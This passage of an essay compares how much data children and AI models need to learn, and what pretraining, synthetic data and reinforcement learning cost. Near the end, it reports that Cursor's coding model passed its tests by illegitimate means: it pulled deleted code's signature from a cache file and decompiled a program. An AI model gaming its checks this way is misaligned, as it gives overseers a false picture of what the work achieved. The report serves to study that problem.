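A child also sees, hears and touches the things that the words describe. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes per second. The total is about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 57 times the size of a training set of 10 trillion tokens. His rate is probably too high. Measurements of guinea pig retinas by Koch and colleagues in 2006 suggest about 10 bits per second for each nerve fibre, whereas LeCun assumed 80. At the lower rate, with an allowance for the overlap between the two eyes, a 12-year-old has received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is still about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text, if each token carries about 4 bits.

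However, most of what reaches the eye is repetitive. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, gives the example of someone sitting in a room looking at a computer screen, and calls the raw data rate meaningless. He also points out that blind and deaf people often reason normally, although they may do worse on language tasks. If intelligence depended on the volume of sensory data, losing sight, which supplies most of it, should severely impair reasoning. This is a good argument against measuring human learning by the bits the senses take in, but a weaker one against the idea that some non-verbal experience helps, since a blind child still learns by touch and sound that objects are solid and that dropped things fall.

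Evolution may have supplied part of the difference. Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that children hear too little to work out the grammar of their language unless they are born with limits on which grammars they consider. But the genome holds only about 750 megabytes, nearly all of it unrelated to language, while Llama 3's training text contains nearly 8 terabytes of information at 4 bits per token. *AI Learning Efficiency* notes that anything the genome stores about language would also have to work for every language. The genome could contain an excellent way of learning, or drives such as curiosity that direct a child towards useful experience, but not a large body of knowledge.

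People also bring a great deal of earlier learning to any new task. Dubey and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a simple platform game. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, disguised the ladders and removed other clues to how things work. Players took less than two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the altered version. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent 16 years or more learning how objects and people move. A network that starts with random parameters has to learn that too.

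A fairer comparison would use a network that has already been trained on general data. A trained language model can often pick up an invented notation from a single example, or use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the manual once. At that stage, it seems to learn about as quickly as a person. But it needed trillions of tokens to get there, and the gap between the data that models and people need is in that earlier training.

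Finally, Llama 3 learns far more than any person does, and nobody could answer questions on as many subjects. Byrnes guessed that GPT-3 holds about 100 times as much general knowledge as one person. If the same is true of Llama 3, and if the data needed grows in proportion to the amount learned, the ratio of 58,000 would fall to about 600. Both assumptions are rough. Breadth therefore probably accounts for a large part of the gap, but a factor in the hundreds would remain unexplained.

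### What can a model learn from a child's share of words?

Researchers can control for breadth of knowledge by training a model on as many words as a child hears and testing it only on what children learn. The BabyLM Challenge has done this every year since 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. A child hears about 10 million words in the first two to five years.

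The main test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best scores so far are 81% for models trained on 10 million words and 86% for models trained on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%. On the challenge's own tests, the first year's winning design beat models trained on trillions of words.

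That sounds as though the gap has nearly closed, but the models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear and still learn. For example, English speakers can shorten "who do you want to invite?" to "who do you wanna invite?", but most would reject "who do you wanna come?" as a version of "who do you want to come?". On a test of such cases, a small model trained on 10 million words scored 65%, where guessing gives 50%. Models hardly did better than chance at the rules for forming questions, and going from 10 to 50 million words didn't help. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words. (That count is higher than Warstadt and colleagues' rates would give, but it is still below the limit for the larger models.)

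The models also have an advantage over children in that they may go through their text ten times, while a child hears most sentences once. But they don't benefit from text that resembles the speech children hear. A model trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on the main test as one trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Putting easier sentences first hasn't reliably helped either.

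Progress has been uneven. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry with the 100-million-word limit beat the previous year's winner on the combined language tests. A model that also received pictures did worse than the organisers' existing models, although the organisers suspect that the way they supplied the images held it back. The models also couldn't reliably learn a new task from examples in their input. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the mechanism for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 18 times what a 13-year-old has heard. This delay fits Cotra's suspicion that networks can learn quickly only after a long and inefficient period of learning how.

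The challenge matches a child's words but not a child's computing. The organisers' strongest model for the larger limit has 120 million parameters and processes 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats:

6 × (1.2 × 10⁸) × (1.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

On Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain does about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 13 years, about 350,000 times as much. The results therefore show what small networks can learn from little text, and a much larger network might learn more. The 2025 entries that used more compute didn't score noticeably better in either of the main text-only categories, so they don't support this possibility, but all the entries were tiny compared with a brain. The 2026 round keeps the same word limits and adds Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

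### More computing in place of more text

The simplest way to use more compute on the same text is to repeat it. Muennighoff and colleagues measured in 2023 how quickly repeats lose their value, and fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

equivalent tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. The constant 15 is rounded.

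| Passes | Worth as much as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times the text |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| No limit | 16 times |

The first few repeats are almost as good as new text, but after about 40 passes there is hardly anything left to gain.

This may be too optimistic about many passes. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of web text and found that too many passes made the models worse. The models overfitted, meaning they learned accidental details of the training text that don't hold for other text. Making the model larger didn't solve the problem, and with the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen overfitting, but they left out most of the affected runs when they fitted their formula.

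Kim and colleagues then tried to find the best result that 200 million tokens could give if compute were free. They made two main changes:

1. They greatly increased weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small and so discourages overfitting. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models did better again, and the trend pointed to a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.
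2. They trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns, so the average is better than any one of them. With an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models, the projected loss was 3.34, or 3.27 after further adjustment.

By combining the two, they projected a loss that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to reach. Running many models for every answer would take a lot of compute, so they also trained one model to imitate the average of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit. In a separate test, they gave existing models further training in mathematics. An ensemble trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens did better than a model trained in the normal way on 73 billion.

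A public contest called Slowrun has produced a larger saving in data. Entrants get 100 million tokens and unlimited compute, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens, a tenfold saving. Training the group takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP per pass through the data, as much as training one of its 1.8-billion-parameter members on 1 billion tokens for a single pass.

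The measure may exaggerate such gains. In the reference results in *q0* (2026), a paper on the same contest, loss falls from 4.73 at 100 million tokens to 3.05 at a billion, but only to 2.97 at 1.4 billion, so lowering loss by another 0.08 raises the measured saving from tenfold to fourteenfold. Even a tenfold saving at Llama 3's scale, which nobody has demonstrated, would only reduce the ratio from 58,000 to 5,800.

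### Would a brain-sized model learn faster?

Some people who work on deep learning think most of the gap comes from how companies choose to train their models. Text has been plentiful, so companies have trained fairly small models on a lot of it instead of getting as much as possible out of each page. A brain, by contrast, has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses and only one lifetime of experience. Larger models learn more from each token, so a brain might need little data mainly because it is so large.

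Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, about 0.035 of Llama 3's excess error of 0.12 comes from its limited size and 0.083 from its limited data. An infinitely large model would have no error from size, so it could reach the same total error with 4.5 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion, or about 3.5 times less data. If the law held everywhere, size would explain almost none of the gap.

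But the law describes models trained in the usual way, mostly on fresh text. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that larger models can benefit much more when the training settings suit them. Their largest model had 7 parameters per token of text. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses that takes in 270 million tokens has about 370,000 synapses per token, so their experiments provide very little evidence about what happens at that ratio.

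Gwern proposes training models with trillions of parameters on a small, varied and carefully filtered set of text, changing the parameters in unusually large steps, to test whether they can learn to generalise as well as people do. He expects such a model to perform badly for most of its training and then settle into a solution that generalises that well. He calls the idea speculative, and until someone tries it there is no strong reason to think this late improvement would happen.

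Self-driving cars may be another case of small models needing more data. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, far more than anyone drives in a lifetime, and the company also trains its software on billions of simulated miles. But a driving system has to fit on a computer in the car. The one in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters, while the brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. The size of the car's computer can't be the whole explanation, though, because no existing general-purpose program could spend 18 years on videos, books and games and then learn to drive in 30 hours, whatever computer it ran on.

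Another possibility is that people learn by imagining. Some AI systems similarly learn to predict what will happen in a game, then practise inside their own predictions. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, played 26 Atari games for about two hours each and beat the human comparison score on 15 of them. It failed badly at others, such as Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a player has to explore sensibly to find them. It scored 100 there, compared with a human score of about 70,000. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without practising in the game itself.

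These systems need little real experience because they do much more computing with each piece of it. It is less clear whether people do the same. A person replaying a chess game in his head barely takes in anything else, so replay takes time away from new experience. If people do have a better method, nobody has yet written it down, and how much compute it would save is a separate question.

### How much text is left?

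Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text is equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for poor quality and for training on the same text more than once. They expected training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

That period has begun as of late 2026, but the published figures don't show that the text has run out. Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, one of the largest training sets that any company has disclosed. Even if people had written all of it, that would be about an eighth of the estimated stock. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't disclose how much text they use, so they may be closer to the limit.

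The growth rates still point to a shortage. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows 3% a year, while compute for pretraining grows fourfold. With Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, fourfold growth in compute doubles the number of training tokens each year. A training set that doubled every year from the size of Qwen 3's in 2025 would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2028. The 2030 run described at the start of this section would use 800 trillion tokens, more than twice the stock.

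Progress would continue despite a shortage of this kind, but each improvement would require more compute. Developers could train larger models on the same text or average several models, as in the experiments above. The more serious problem is that much of what skilled workers know was never on the web.

### Making more data

Synthetic data, which a machine generates, works best when a program can check it. A model can write many mathematics problems with solutions, and its developer can keep only those with correct solutions. Checking a proof or running a program is usually easier than writing one, so the checked examples can teach the next model to do something the last one couldn't do reliably. Games are an extreme case. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, needed only the rules and about four hours of play against itself to master chess.

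Companies also train small models on the output of large ones. This saves a lot of compute on the small model, but someone must already have trained the large one.

A model can also learn more from text it already has. Yang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of documents on similar subjects, trained a model to write one document of a pair from the other, and added its output to the training set. On question-answering tests, this gave up to about 60% of the improvement that came from 20 times as much real text. Lee and colleagues (2026) began training without text, using 160 million tokens of patterns made by simple random rules, which the model had to work out to predict what came next. Afterwards it learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. The savings from both methods are again small compared with the gap between models and people.

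For skills that a program can't easily check, companies pay experts. They also buy practice environments, which are simulated workplaces or games where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, spending on data from outside suppliers has grown to billions of dollars a year, still much less than the tens of billions spent on compute. The difference is smaller when the companies' own data generation is included, which some guesses put at about 20% of compute.

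If an expert costs $100 an hour, $1 billion pays for 10 million hours, or about 5,000 working years. That is ten years of one expert's work in each of 500 occupations. A human apprentice could learn any of those jobs from ten years of an expert's attention, but a model that needed hundreds of times as much experience would learn very little from it.

Companies also can't always find the right people, even when they have the money. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. He told Transformer that the work needs people who are very good at breaking into AI systems, and there aren't many of them. He said companies that try to go too fast will "just produce slop". Recording experts while they work would be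 quicker, but the recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods.

Synthetic data doesn't solve this problem. To generate realistic practice in managing a factory or treating patients, a model must already understand how factories and patients behave, which is what the practice was supposed to teach. If a simulated customer accepts a bad answer, the model will be trained to give that answer over thousands of attempts. Running and scoring all these attempts also takes compute.

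### Could data hold back an automated laboratory?

Many forecasts of very fast progress assume that AI will first take over AI research and then quickly learn everything else. The automated researchers would generate their own data, design a better learning method, and need only a little human data for each new field. In 2026 several people disputed this assumption.

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that data would slow the process down even at the first stage. AI research includes running huge computing clusters, coordinating dozens of projects and judging which ideas are worth trying. People learn these things by doing them, and much of what they know isn't written down. Making the chips involves still more knowledge of this kind. Even if every employee at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, wore a camera and explained their work aloud,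 Reed thinks it would take months to collect enough recordings to begin training, the first attempt would fail, and researchers would then have to learn how to use such data. He expects delays like these to add several years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly expects models to need huge numbers of examples of experts at work in every field.

Tom Davidson, whose compute model appeared earlier, thinks the data limit will be overcome. People can learn from very little data, so automated researchers could look for a method that does the same. A method that let a model learn law, computer games and drug discovery quickly would probably work for other jobs too, just as people who change careers keep general skills such as language. He also expects companies to pay for whatever data they still need.

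Reed answers that efficient learning doesn't help when the data doesn't exist. Nobody can supply reliable examples of how to run a company well for decades, because even people can't predict what will work. This is a strong point about machines meant to be far better than people, but it matters less for human-level AI, since human managers don't have those examples either. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person could learn a job at TSMC the way new employees do. That might take months or years, and many copies could learn different jobs at the same time.

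Davidson's reply works if someone finds such a learner, but until then Reed and Patel have the better case. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports them. In Epoch AI's tests, models hardly improved at a board game with experience, and they did better at coding than at work that needed judgement. A shortage of good data outside coding and mathematics would produce these results, although they may also arise because judgement is harder to score.

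Models could still replace many workers without learning efficiently, because a company can train a model once and run as many copies as it likes. Suppose a person needs 5,000 hours to learn a job and a model needs 100 times as many, or 500,000 hours. Across an occupation with a million workers, that is half an hour of each person's time. In a specialism with only 100 people, it is about two and a half years of everyone's full-time work, and the job may have changed by then. Much frontier AI research is closer to the second case.

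## What does it cost to learn by trying and being scored?

When people can't supply enough examples of a skill, a developer can use reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts tasks, and each attempt gets a score, which may come from a person, another model or a program that checks the answer. A training algorithm then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the higher-scoring attempts.

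Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had a model try each mathematics problem 16 times. Their algorithm then made the tokens in attempts that scored above the average of the 16 more likely, and those in below-average attempts less likely. This method is blunt, because if a correct solution includes 5,000 tokens spent on an idea that led nowhere, the algorithm reinforces those tokens too.

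### How much can a model learn from one score?

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a fraction p of its attempts, a pass/fail score carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

| Success rate | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 |

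A success that comes once in 100 attempts carries 6.6 bits of information, but each failure carries almost none, so the average is only 0.08 bits per attempt. The formula is symmetrical between success and failure, so the average is the same for a task that the model gets right 99% of the time.

The same problem appears in Khatri and colleagues' method. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average, so the algorithm has no basis for adjusting the model. When the success rate is 1 in 100, this happens 85% of the time. Khatri and colleagues got better final results by leaving such problems out of each update and by permanently dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time.

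Predicting text gives a model much more frequent feedback than trying and being scored. The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can guess much of what comes next, so Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of training. A pass or fail supplies at most one bit, and a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets one, which is at most 0.0001 bits per token. For long software tasks, Ord guesses a million tokens per attempt. Overall, he estimates that predicting text supplies between a thousand and a million times as much information per unit of compute.

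Ord acknowledges that these are limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn far less. Much of the information in web text is also useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas knowing whether a program worked is nearly always useful. The ratio of bits therefore overstates the difference in useful learning, though nobody knows by how much.

### What would ten billion attempts cost?

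Suppose a model uses 10¹¹ parameters for each token and writes 10⁵ tokens per attempt. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token:

- one attempt: 10¹¹ × 2 × 10⁵ = 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP
- ten billion attempts: 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Writing the attempts alone takes about five times the compute of Llama 3's final training run. Learning from them brings the total to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, or 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This excludes the pass through a reference model, which *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) treats as optional. A developer can skip the learning step for attempts that carry no information, but only after generating them.

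If half the attempts succeed, the ten billion scores contain at most 1.25 gigabytes of information. At 3 bits per token, Llama 3's training text contained about 6 terabytes, nearly 5,000 times as much. But 1.25 gigabytes is slightly more than Byrnes's guess for the size of one person's general knowledge, so a learner that used every bit could in principle learn a great deal.

Longer tasks cost more per attempt. Ord's guess of a million tokens was for o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. If the number of tokens rises in proportion to human working time, the writing alone would cost:

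| Task | Tokens per attempt | FLOP per attempt | FLOP for 10¹⁰ attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics problem | 10⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.5 hours of programming | 10⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A 40-hour week | 3 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| A 2,000-hour year | 10⁹ | 3 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10³⁰ |

Practice on week-long tasks would use about a quarter of the compute of the largest training run that Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030. Practice on year-long tasks would use more than ten times the compute of that run. Cotra's formula accounts for this increase with task length by multiplying compute by the effective horizon.

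The number of attempts matters just as much, and ten billion is only an example. A model that needed a million attempts at a year-long task would use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than Grok 4's whole training run. Whether a million would be enough depends on how good the model is when it starts practising.

### Some practice can't be hurried

For many tasks, time would be a tighter limit than compute. Khatri and colleagues' longest run made 7,400 updates in sequence, each using attempts by a recent version of the model. If every attempt had taken a week, the run would have lasted 142 years. Their system lets the model being trained get up to eight updates ahead of the copies making attempts, but even with eight weeks of work overlapping, the run would have taken about 18 years.

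More chips would allow more attempts in each round, which might reduce the number of rounds, but each round would still take a week. The length of a round is not a serious obstacle for programming, because a model can do in minutes what takes a person hours. But a faster model would not shorten a drug trial or a sales campaign. The alternative is to practise in a simulation, which must be realistic enough that what the model learns there also works in the real world.

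### AlphaStar had a perfect simulator

StarCraft was an unusually easy case in this respect because the game itself was the simulator, DeepMind could run many copies at once, and every match ended with a reliable score. It was hard in other ways because a match lasts about ten minutes and includes thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how AlphaStar first learned by imitating recorded human games, which was enough to put it above 84% of ranked players. Then 12 agents, each training on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, played in a league against one another and their own earlier versions. The main agents more often faced opponents that tended to beat them, so they played fewer easy games. The final version ranked above 99.8% of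 players.

Accounts of how much it played differ widely. The technology site bit-tech quotes DeepMind as saying that each agent in an earlier version played up to 200 years of StarCraft in 14 days, using 16 TPUs. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* reports that Oriol Vinyals also gave roughly 200 years for the Grandmaster version. Cotra's figure, cited earlier, was 400,000 years. If the final league played at the earlier version's rate per chip, its 12 agents played about 15,000 years in total. Counting the whole league instead of one agent would then explain only part of the difference.

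AlphaStar's two hundred years of play amount to about ten million games, and the results of those games contain at most 1.3 megabytes of information. That is very little for such a large improvement in play, but AlphaStar also had other feedback, including rewards for following human strategies and running estimates of who was winning.

It also started with human data. In a simplified test with limited training, the full method reached a rating of 1,540, while a version without human data reached only 149. The game's own "very easy" opponent was rated 418. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, and is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of steps needed to build and use them well. The test shows that human examples saved a great deal of practice, though a longer run without them might also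 have succeeded.

### How do language models improve with practice?

Khatri and colleagues ran the first large systematic study of this question, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. They found that progress followed an S-shaped curve:

share of the possible gain achieved = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

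C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the best recipe, B was about 2, so three times C_mid gives 90% of the possible gain and ten times gives 99%. Beyond that, more practice on the same problems adds almost nothing.

The curve, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The best score a model could reach depended on the method. Storing some numbers more precisely in the model's last layer raised the estimated best score from 52% to 61% of problems solved. Longer attempts and larger batches of problems also raised it. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, surpassed the small model's performance with a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning.

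So the number of attempts needed to learn a skill isn't fixed. A better method or a better starting model can reduce it, and without either, even unlimited attempts may not be enough. The study's main limitation is that its test problems resembled its training problems. Scores also rose on a separate mathematics competition, but the researchers left open how far such learning carries over to other kinds of work.

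### Ord's case against scaling practice

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues from OpenAI's published charts that practice gives poor returns at the frontier. His reasoning goes like this:

1. On a mathematics competition, giving OpenAI's o1 model 100 times as much inference compute raised its score from about 20% to 80%.
2. Multiplying the compute for reinforcement learning by 100 raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes a factor of 10,000.
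3. Earlier research suggests that 100 times as much pretraining, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, is worth about 1,000 times as much inference.
4. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference does, so matching that step would take about 1,000,000 times as much practice.

The early gains nevertheless took little extra compute, because companies began with so little reinforcement learning. In Ord's example, increasing it tenfold raises the total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord thought companies might get another jump or two in reasoning ability before further increases became too expensive.

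Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for the factor of 10,000 is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its original chart, and Ord measured slopes from a few points. Methods have probably improved since then, as Khatri and colleagues' recipe gave more than twice the slope of an older one, although at much smaller scale. Epoch AI adds that practice lets models do some tasks they could not have done with any amount of extra inference, and that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year.

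If the slope doubled, the factor of 10,000 would become 100 and the factor of a million would become 1,000. Even then, a company that already used as much compute for practice as for pretraining would have to multiply its total training compute by about 500 to gain as much as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ord's exact numbers are doubtful, but he is probably right that companies can't keep getting large gains from practice without adding much to their total training compute. The slowdown he expected had not appeared by late 2026. That is only weak evidence against him, because he allowed for further jumps and outsiders can't tell how much of the recent progress came from practice.

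### How large is its share of training compute?

SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reported in June 2025 that companies were generally spending much less on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. Reinforcement learning's share of spending has since grown quickly, at least among companies that have disclosed it.

| Model | Released | Compared with pretraining compute | Source of the figure |
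|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% | DeepSeek, cited by Khatri and colleagues |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 100% | Ord's reading of an xAI chart |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Over 100% | Cursor |

The last figure, from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), covers all training after pretraining. Cursor, which makes programming software, increased reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same base model and reported that performance on its own coding tests was still climbing. It didn't publish the amounts of compute.

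Practice can take a large share of compute and still depend on pretraining. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training on a single base model, GPT-4o, but that model already existed. Cursor built its later Composer models on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so Moonshot had already done most of the pretraining. A company that starts from another company's model will spend a larger share of its own compute on practice.

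Research on how best to divide a fixed budget between training stages favours pretraining. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model in which pretraining gets the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. Experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* also gave reinforcement learning a minority share. For a model with 20 million parameters, its best share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Neither result establishes the right split for a frontier model, because the first is theoretical and the second comes from models thousands of times smaller.

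### Why the bill might be smaller

Pretraining can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts gets about 0.00002 bits of information from each score. If pretraining raises its success rate to one in two, it gets nearly 50,000 times as much from each score. The model then needs to learn only which of its existing abilities to use, and when.

Experiments support this. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) describes 41 small models that were trained on cube puzzles and differed only in their amount of pretraining. Apart from the weakest group, models whose internal activity better represented the state of the cube gained more from reinforcement learning. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, reports the same pattern in a commercial coding model, where lower pretraining loss led to better results after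 reinforcement learning.

A developer can also get more than one bit from an attempt by giving partial credit. A score with eight equally likely levels carries 3 bits. Ord notes that a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32, but he doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Even 32 bits would be very little feedback for an attempt of a million tokens.

Comments on particular mistakes help more than a final score. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that its models' attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one mistake may hardly affect the score. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and carries on, Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next tokens. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the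 hint. This gives detailed feedback where the mistake happened, but a person or program must first recognise the mistake and know what would have helped.

### Does practice on short tasks carry over to long ones?

If it does, developers can avoid most of the resource use shown in the lower rows of the table of task lengths. Suppose a task has 69 steps, the model gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The model then completes the task half the time. Scoring only the result gives 1 bit, while scoring every step gives 69 × 0.08 ≈ 5.6 bits for the same amount of generated text. If practising this way halves the error rate to 0.5%, the model can complete 138-step tasks half the time without having practised on any that long.

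Scoring a long task step by step works when the task consists of steps that a grader can check separately. Managing a project also involves choosing the steps and noticing when the plan no longer makes sense. A model might learn little about either if someone else chooses the steps.

The length of task that AI systems can complete has risen quickly since 2024. This would be expected if practice on short tasks carried over to longer ones, but companies were also paying for more and longer practice. Ord infers that GPT-5 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3. GPT-5 could do tasks about 2.4 times as long (214 minutes, compared with about 90). OpenAI could therefore have made the same number of attempts at proportionally longer tasks and still had compute left over.

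Claude Mythos Preview reached a task length of at least 16 hours about seven months after GPT-5, at least 4.5 times GPT-5's length. If Epoch AI's trend held, the compute used for the largest training runs grew about 2.4 times in that period. Task length therefore seems to have grown faster than compute, but better algorithms could account for the difference, and the two models come from different companies. The record is compatible with a lot of carry-over but isn't strong evidence for it. Outsiders can't measure carry-over without knowing how long the training tasks were, which companies generally don't publish.

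There is also some evidence that models end up performing better when they are allowed longer attempts during training. When Khatri and colleagues raised the maximum length of an attempt from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model learned more slowly at first but eventually did better than one trained with the lower limit. Part of that advantage may simply have come from having more room to reason.

### When scoring is the expensive part

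The calculations so far leave out the resources needed for scoring. Scoring takes almost none for StarCraft, mathematics problems with known answers and programs with good tests, and reinforcement learning has worked best on these sorts of task. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that o1's biggest gains were in fields where a program could check the answer.

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) counts scoring as a separate use of compute, alongside making attempts and learning from them. With a fixed budget, a developer who wants a better grader has to accept a smaller model, fewer attempts or fewer updates. A grading model as large as the one being trained uses about 2 FLOP per parameter to read each token, which would raise the 8 FLOP counted above to 10. That increase is manageable if the grader only has to read the attempt. If it has to reason at length or repeat the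 work, scoring may take as much compute as the attempt.

Human graders cost far more than the computing. Writing and learning from one attempt of 10⁵ tokens takes 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about 200 seconds on an H100 at 40% of its peak speed. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that is 11 cents. An expert who spends ten minutes grading the attempt, at $100 an hour, costs about $17. For ten billion attempts, the chips would cost $1.1 billion and the experts about $170 billion. A developer can train a model to predict the experts' scores from a much smaller sample, but the outcome then depends on how well that model scores work unlike anything in the sample.

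Small grading errors can ruin the feedback on hard tasks. Suppose a model succeeds once in 100 attempts and the grader is right 98% of the time. Out of 10,000 attempts, the grader passes 98 of the 100 successes, but it also passes 198 of the 9,900 failures. About two-thirds of the attempts that the algorithm reinforces are failures. The algorithm may also reinforce whatever caused the grader to pass those failures, so that such errors become more common as training goes on.

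Even automatic tests have this problem. To make practice tasks for Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working program, then asked the model to write it again and scored the result with the program's existing tests. The model sometimes found other ways to pass. In one case, it recovered the deleted code's function signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out for itself. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring tools, which add to the cost of scoring.

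Many jobs don't have even this good a test. A research director may not know for years whether a project was worth starting, and the outcome depends partly on luck and other people's work. A developer could instead ask experienced directors to score proposals right away. The model would then learn to write proposals that directors like, but the developer would have to carry some of them out to find out how often they lead to useful discoveries.

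## How much compute goes into finding the method rather than using it?

The last section covered only the resources needed to train one model with a known method. Finding a method that works also takes compute.

Evolution was the outer loop, the search that produced a brain able to learn from birth. A human childhood is an inner loop, in which one person learns using such a brain. Cotra's anchors put a childhood at 10²⁴ FLOP and evolution at 10⁴¹, so by her estimates the search took 10¹⁷ times as much compute as one childhood. For an AI company, the final training run is the inner loop, and the experiments that lead up to it are the outer loop.

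### Engineers in place of evolution

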